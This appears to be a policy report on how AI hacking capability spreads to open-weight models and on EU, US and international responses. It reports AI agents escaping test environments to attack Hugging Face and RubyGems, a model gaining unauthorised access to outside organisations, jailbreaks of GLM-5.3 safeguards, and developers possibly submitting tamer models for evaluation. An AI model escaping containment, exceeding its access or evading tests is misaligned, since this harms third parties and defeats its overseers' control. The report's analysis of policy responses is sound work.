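A second developer can reach the same capability very quickly. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from two models by rival companies, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic restricted its model, but that could not stop OpenAI from building another. Export controls can slow a rival that has no chips except those it smuggles in, but they don't affect a well-supplied competitor in the same country.

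In "distillation", a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, which is cheaper than starting from nothing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from a busy programmer's activity. The copy usually learns only part of what the original can do.

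Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which a fast office connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, giving security staff much longer to notice it.

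Resold access is the easiest route to close once it is in use. A reseller opens accounts in a permitted country, or steals other people's, and sells access to customers the developer would have refused. The model's safeguards still work, and the developer can cancel the accounts.

### Three months or seven?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

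The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, because nobody has released a better open-weight model. If each successor took 100 days to arrive and was also 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 days to 164 before falling back, and would average 114 days, a little under four months. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

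Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI builds its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

The two estimates differ partly because a model can be good at general work and weaker at hacking. They also compare different models. Epoch AI published its figure before Kimi's weights were available, and its index includes Mythos Preview, while Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. A powerful model with a restricted release can therefore lengthen Epoch AI's estimate of the lag without affecting Raschka's.

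AISI's own tests fall between the two. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models plan and carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. One attack involved 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thought it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

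AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the open-weight Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, a model from the same family as Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June.

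AISI concludes that openly available hacking ability has risen while its lag behind the frontier has "broadly held". For a hospital, the level of ability matters more than the lag, because the frontier is improving fast and attackers get much better tools every year even if the lag stays at five months.

### What benchmark lags leave out

A single benchmark can hide the lag. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. On Epoch AI's wider set of tests, however, GLM-5.3 was more than six months behind.

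Public tests can also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if the questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

Laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased, so the lag between the best model built and the best one anyone can download is longer than Raschka's 93 days. The extra lag gives defenders more time only if the laboratory uses the unreleased model to help them or warns them about it.

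Other omissions make the lag look longer than it is for criminals. A closed model may be better at hacking but refuse to help, while a weaker open-weight model does whatever its user asks. Results also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and lets it keep working without a person. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models without this software understates the danger. An attacker with better software could make last year's model more dangerous without changing its weights.

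The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which slows some attackers, although a criminal can rent the servers. Smaller models reach similar capabilities later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### What happens to a $10,000 task

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost:

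- after six months, $10,000 ÷ 13^0.5 ≈ $2,800
- after twelve months, $10,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $770

Suppose a gang expects to steal $2,000 from a small company. The attack loses money if it costs $10,000 or even $2,800, but it is worth doing once the cost falls to $770, even though the company hasn't changed and the AI is no more capable than it was a year before.

The price may fall faster for a new capability. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. If the early rate held for six months, the $10,000 task would then cost about $1,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. At the fivefold rate, the task would still cost $2,000 after a year, and the gang would only break even.

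None of these benchmarks involves hacking, but AISI's cost data offer a rough check. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. This 2.5-fold fall is close to the 2.4-fold fall that a 13-fold annual rate implies over four months. The fall between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months apart, was much steeper, from $12.50 to 28 cents. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and a company trying to win customers may charge less than its real costs.

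### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The NCSC thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

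Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

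These reports differ in how well they connect the harm to AI. The NCSC described the attackers' tools, which is fairly direct evidence. The FBI also identified AI-enabled campaigns, but a campaign can target a power company without getting in. The Japanese figure counts reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. The count can also jump for other reasons. For example, if thieves break into one payroll company with 300 clients, each client may have to file a report.

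GLM-5.3 came out in August and the NCSC dates the rise from September, which suggests a link, but other things changed at about the same time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of serious software flaws that became public in what people now call "Black October". Once a flaw is public, criminals can attack it with ordinary scripts. AI may still have contributed, because defenders use it to find flaws, and attackers then study the fixes.

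Writing in September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria (2026) saw good evidence that criminals used AI to write fraudulent emails, copy websites and run parts of attacks. Sanabria had not yet seen an increase in "zero-days", attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and suspected that criminals were doing well enough with older flaws.

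This fits the NCSC's account. Suppose a gang can try to break into 1,000 organisations a month by hand, and 2 per cent of them have left an old flaw unrepaired. The gang gets into 20. If AI lets it try 8,000 a month, it gets into 160 without discovering any new flaws. AI caused the additional 140 breaches, but the organisations could have prevented all 160 by installing the repairs.

Not every attack depended on open weights. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios, but such agents can run on either open-weight or closed models. A ban on publishing weights would still have left attackers with resold access to closed models, and nobody has published a count showing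 whether open weights or resold access did more damage.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can alter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, warned in February that developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them and that users can remove the safeguards. The UN's scientific panel gave the same warning in July. The report also said these models benefit research and users with few resources. The experts were unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

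Later tests support the warning about safeguards, and several found that users hardly needed to remove them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the French non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

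In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against protected versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the comparison, but SaferAI's result for the previous GLM model is consistent with theirs.

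Developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to add to a model later by leaving it out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. This didn't reduce the model's general ability, and the model resisted further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the dangerous material. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can find and repair flaws in a program has most of the knowledge it needs to attack one.

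### Using a few months well

Staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before others get the same capability. The selected organisations that received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes. Suppose testers find a flaw after one month, the software company takes two months to fix it, and a hospital takes another month to install the update. The hospital is protected from that flaw after four months, shortly before a comparable open-weight model arrives in the fifth. A hospital that updates its software only twice a year may still be vulnerable when the model arrives.

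The lag also depends on developers who never agreed to wait. When Axios reported on GLM-5.3 in mid-August, Z.ai limited access to selected security partners in controlled environments, but it released the model more widely the same month. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot offered the model as a service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Those 12 days would have been enough for some outside testing, but not for fixing much software.

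Shared tests before release could show whether a model should be held back longer. Governments often test open-weight models too late to affect the decision to release them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the model's release. The Next Web reports that the voluntary American review of new models leaves out open-weight ones, and the signatories in Paris only acknowledged that users can remove safeguards. To be useful, a test would have to take place before the developer published the weights, with agreement on what result would delay publication. Unless Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek took part, the tests would miss the models that matter most here.

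Governments can issue shared warnings without the developer's cooperation. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Tom Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter for Lawfare, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep such capabilities from criminals. Warnings like this can reach every country on the same day, but they don't tell a hospital with no security staff which server to repair first.

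Strengthening defences helps however the capability spreads, and some of that work falls to software companies. Browser makers sometimes publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. If Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shortened the gap, users in every country would be safer without doing anything.

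These measures work best in combination, but if governments could adopt only one, faster repairs would be the best choice. They are useful even if the next capability spreads in three months instead of seven, and they would have stopped many of the autumn's attacks. They do much less against biological misuse, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Even a few months' delay is therefore more valuable there, and tests before release matter more.

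### Does restricting release do more harm than good?

Criminals don't obey access rules, so restricting a capability may keep it from more defenders than attackers. While ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was waiting for access to Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 became available to any criminal with the hardware. ENISA and the developers of a payment system in Nairobi could also download it, without asking the US government or Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, acknowledge that its abilities can help defenders.

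Restrictions also harm people who have nothing to do with security. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes two examples in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026): a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers whose phones can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a signal. These users need models they can alter and run themselves. Mozilla has an interest in open software, but large AI companies have little commercial reason to serve either group.

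The NCSC's findings strengthen this case. If good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, governments could get most of the protection by paying for updates and backups, without limiting what anyone may publish. Lambert saw October's strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

This argument is convincing against restricting a model that adds little to what people can already download. If five open-weight models can carry out the same attack, withholding a sixth protects hardly anyone and deprives its honest users. The argument is much weaker for the first model with a new dangerous ability. Until that model is released, not all attackers have the tool, and defenders may need those months to repair flaws that good practice alone wouldn't have covered. A model should therefore be compared with the best one already available to the public, and a restriction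 should end once a similar model is out. Supporters of a restriction also need to get the model to defenders abroad before criminals have the same capability.

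## How far does one country's law reach?

Portugal has little direct power over the developers whose models could endanger its hospitals, but it belongs to the European Union, a market of about 450 million people that most of those developers want to sell to. A Californian or Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act, just as a Korean carmaker has to meet European brake standards.

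### Who has to comply, and with what

Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that does this for free is still a provider. A provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

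The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out providers' basic duties. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These providers must protect the models' weights from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

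The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which a data centre with 20,000 chips could perform in about two weeks. To estimate the figure for a language model, engineers often multiply the parameters the model uses at any one time by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. For Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, that gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

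Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, so it falls well below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities, but officials first have to find out that it is dangerous.

The EU postponed parts of the Act through a regulation called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay mainly concerns systems the Act classes as "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers kept their original dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The table combines these dates with the new ones from 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

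| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those providers; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
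| August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model and order its provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

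### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Such requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

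The summer's accidents soon gave officials more specific questions to ask. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

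A Commission spokesperson said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced a recall or a fine so far.

The Act may not cover models that escape during tests, a doubt raised by Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. It does cover "testing in real world conditions", but defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

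The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties to assess and reduce risks begin with a model's large pre-training run and last until its retirement. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. If that report was compulsory, the Act must cover at least some accidents during testing. The Commission's reading is better for public safety, since an escaped model does the same damage before release as after. But it is hard to apply to a model the developer never plans to sell in Europe, and a court may eventually have to decide.

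Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could say it had shut down the model and moved to another one. Pandit suggested that regulators might require limits on internet access until the provider fixed the safety problem. Such limits would be more useful than recalling a model after it escapes, because the next model will go through the same test environment.

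Checking such measures takes specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August.

### A closed model, a download and an attack

Suppose an American developer sells a closed model to a bank in Lisbon. The AI Office can require the developer to hand over its test results, give evaluators access and fix a dangerous fault. If the developer refuses, it risks a fine and the loss of its European customers. It probably has European bank accounts or an Irish subsidiary, so the Commission can collect the fine. Withdrawing the model from the European market would also work, because the developer can switch off access there.

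If a Chinese developer posts an open-weight model online and a software company in Lisbon downloads it, the developer is still a provider under the Act. The Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the AI Office can ask this developer the same questions as the American one. It can also order the developer to take the model down, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

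Collecting a fine would be harder if the developer had no property or paying customers in the EU. Privacy regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024 the authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and disputed that European law applied to it. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the first decision. American courts generally don't collect foreign fines, though they often enforce foreign awards of damages.

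The Lisbon company is much easier to reach. If it builds a product on the Chinese model, it has to follow the Act's rules for that product, and a regulator can order it to stop selling. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, it can count as the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release. National authorities would do much of this work, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to 高.

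Finally, suppose a gang outside Europe uses the same model to lock the computers of a hospital in Porto. Portuguese criminal law covers the attack because the computers are in Portugal, so prosecutors can charge the gang. Arresting its members requires help from the country where they live, and some countries, including Russia, do not extradite their own citizens. The EU can freeze attackers' European assets and ban them from travelling to Europe, as it first did in 2020 with hackers from Russia, China and North Korea. These sanctions have little effect on a gang that keeps its money elsewhere.

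The AI Office could ask the model's developer whether it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks, and fine the developer if it hadn't. The attack alone doesn't prove a breach, because a developer can take every required precaution and still have its model misused. European law has the least power over the attacker and the most over the victim, the hospital, which has the clearest duties. EU cybersecurity law requires the hospital to manage its own security and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of noticing a serious incident, and national regulators can fine it if it doesn't.

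### The White House Accord

The US government has more direct power over the American developers, but so far it has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

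*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the Accord's first deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

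The six companies in the Accord have not agreed when their auditors must finish, so a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December, before any examination had begun. The standards are also internal to each company, so all six could differ. The government can't fine a company under the Accord for missing a date, though a company may not want to annoy an administration that has already used an export order against a developer. The White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

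Other countries would benefit from some of these safeguards without doing anything. If OpenAI builds a test environment that its agents can't escape, whether by choice or because the AI Office forces it to, an Australian government database and a hospital in Kenya are both safer. This is because how a company develops its models affects everyone the models can reach. Restrictions on sales don't spread in the same way, because a developer whose model the Commission bans from the EU can go on selling it in Kenya.

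Foreigners also have no say in what the auditors check. An American auditor might carefully test whether a model helps with biological weapons but never test whether it refuses harmful requests in Swahili. The Kenyan government would want to see the audit, but the dated commitments don't require the companies to show it to anyone abroad. The commitments also don't cover the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open-weight models.

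### Who pays a victim abroad?

Fines and audits don't compensate the people an accident harms. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a hospital in Nairobi. Surgeons have to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers lasting injury as a result. The patient would have to get through three stages to receive any money.

The patient must first prove who caused the harm. After an escape, the developer's logs may show what the agent did, if a court can obtain them. If a gang used a downloaded model instead, there might be no logs, and the model's developer would blame the gang. Slower harms are even harder to trace. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer detection software that misdiagnoses patients in the global South because its developers trained it on data from rich countries. Those patients may never learn that the software made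 a mistake.

The patient must then find a court that will hear the case. A Kenyan court may accept it because the injury happened in Kenya, but the developer can argue that it does no business there. A Californian court has power over the developer, but it may decline the case if it thinks Kenya is a more suitable place for the trial. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, so an American judge might have to work out how Kenyan law applies to software. Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that differences between national rules make it harder to agree on who is responsible.

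A Kenyan judgment is worth little if the developer has no property in Kenya. The patient would have to ask an American court to enforce it and pay lawyers in both countries. A 2019 treaty, the Hague Judgments Convention, requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

Victims in Europe will soon find it easier to claim compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or European representative. But Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that manufacturers can defend themselves by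 arguing that the product left their control against their will. A developer could try that argument if its AI agent escaped.

### Lessons from nuclear accidents

Tran looks for solutions in other industries whose accidents cross borders and finds the closest parallel in nuclear power. Under the 1960 Paris Convention, the operator of a reactor is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims can claim only against the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty valve. Compensation comes in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the operator's country, then €300 million from the member states together. An accident that did €1 billion of damage would use up the first layer and €300 million of the second.

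For AI, Tran suggests combining strict liability, a single responsible party, pooled compensation funds and risk-sharing between states, but does not propose a specific institution. These suggestions leave difficult choices. A reactor has one operator with a lot of capital, but an AI system may involve a large developer and a small local firm that could not pay for a serious accident. If governments cover the largest losses, taxpayers bear the risk while the companies keep the profits. High insurance minimums could shut out poorer countries. China also stayed outside both main nuclear conventions, and a fund for AI accidents would have a large gap without China.

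The nuclear conventions are also hard to apply to AI because they send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A reactor stands in one place, but an escaped AI agent could start in California and do its damage in Nairobi. If the accident were treated as happening where the agent started, Kenyan victims would have to sue in California.

Escapes are still the best place to begin with strict liability, because the developer controls the test environment, keeps the logs and can buy insurance. Liability would give it a strong reason to prevent accidents. Holding the developer of an open-weight model liable for every crime committed with it would be much less workable, because few insurers would cover the actions of an unlimited number of strangers.

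The treaty closest to this subject is the Framework Convention on AI, written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Countries that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer effective remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates. That would give victims a basis for demanding documents and a way to complain. But each country chooses how to apply the principles to private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention has no compensation fund and no rule on which country's courts should hear a claim.

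The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, not enough signatories had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but US ratification now depends on an administration that rejects global AI governance.

### Do large markets set rules for everyone?

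EU rules can spread abroad without any treaty, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than following those rules everywhere, it will follow them everywhere. Microsoft did something like this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers worldwide. Other governments may then copy the law, as Brazil did with much of the EU's privacy law.

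How far one country's AI law reaches depends on the rule. A developer usually trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so security during training and tests for dangerous abilities will protect customers everywhere. A label on AI-generated images is much easier to limit to Europe, because the company can switch it on only for European users. The AI Act's rules for frontier models should therefore have more effect outside Europe than its labelling rules, even if no other country copies them.

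Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could process images, and Apple delayed its new AI features by several months, both citing European rules. Apple was objecting to a competition law and Meta mainly to uncertainty over privacy, so these cases are weak evidence about the cost of the AI Act. They do show that companies won't accept every rule in exchange for access to the European market. A country with a smaller market has less leverage. If a rule would cost a developer $8 million a year and its Kenyan customers bring in $5 million, the developer will leave Kenya, while the same rule would hardly affect its plans for Europe.

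The threat of removal from the market does not give regulators the power they need over some models. For example, the AI Act has no provision that could force Anthropic to give ENISA earlier access to Mythos 5.

Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology regulation, and in December 2025 the US trade office threatened to restrict European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among them. The EU has since delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, and it had already dropped a proposed directive on AI liability. American pressure probably contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards they needed to comply with the rules were late.

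The EU did not delay its frontier-model rules, which affect American developers most. That is the best evidence that its market still gives it influence, though the Commission hasn't yet tested that influence with a large fine. The EU also seems unwilling to rely on its market alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections were over.

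## Could an international agreement be checked, and would states keep it?

A global AI deal of the kind Brussels was considering in November would last only if states resisted the temptation to cheat. Suppose two states, A and B, promise to keep expensive safeguards on their frontier models, such as several months of testing before release. A state that secretly drops the tests releases its models sooner and gains on the other, commercially and perhaps militarily. The scores in the table are invented, with A's first and B's second.

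| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts them | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B keeps its promise, state A scores 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A scores 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cheat and score 1, when each could have scored 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

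Companies face a similar temptation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that they would slow releases if they saw a threat. Both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### When cheating stops paying

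Inspections can deter cheating only if a state that is caught faces a penalty. Suppose being caught costs a state 4 points, perhaps because other countries stop selling it chips. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating on a partner that complies is worth 5 − 4*p*, which is less than the 3 points from complying once *p* passes 50 per cent. If the penalty is only 2 points, even certain detection doesn't make complying the better choice. Few countries could impose a large enough penalty on the United States or China.

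Those two can punish each other by abandoning the agreement. The cheat then gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, because it scores 1 instead of 3. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the cheat can expect nine more rounds and a loss of 18 points. Below 50 per cent, it can expect less than one more round, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Chatham House describes the US-China race as a contest for superintelligence that would give the winner an advantage "that its rivals could not match". A government that believes this has little reason to worry about losses in later rounds.

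The risk of a shared catastrophe changes the scores even without inspectors. Suppose each state that cuts its safeguards adds a 15 per cent chance of a disaster, such as an AI system that nobody can stop, and the disaster would take 20 points from each state. Each state that cheats then lowers both states' scores by an average of 3 points.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
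| A keeps its safeguards | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A cuts them | 2, −3 | −5, −5 |

A is now better off complying whatever B does, and both states can see this without a treaty. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk. If A thinks the added chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, it will again prefer to cheat if B complies. ABC News reported that Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September. Evidence that changed a president's mind about the danger could improve compliance more than a large inspectorate would.

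### From incident reports to training limits

The promises that states might make differ a great deal in how easily anyone could check them.

| Promise | What could expose a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Victims, journalists and staff | Some incidents never leave the laboratory |
| Use common evaluations | A second tester who gets a different result | The developer may submit a tamer version of its model |
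| Ban specific uses | Intelligence, defectors and physical evidence | The banned use may need very little compute |
| Limit training or capability | An account of the chips and what they computed | The evidence includes commercial and military secrets |

Most of the proposals at the Security Council concerned the first two rows. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for notification of incidents that matter to global security. Unlike Altman, he also asked for verification systems so that states could check one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring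 companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. If an agent escaped, these would help victims find out which of their systems it had accessed.

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, as Yoshua Bengio urged at the same meeting. The definition GCSP describes includes stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. Most of these are serious enough to report within days. "Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad, though, because it would cover a chatbot swearing at a customer, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to file thousands of reports a day.

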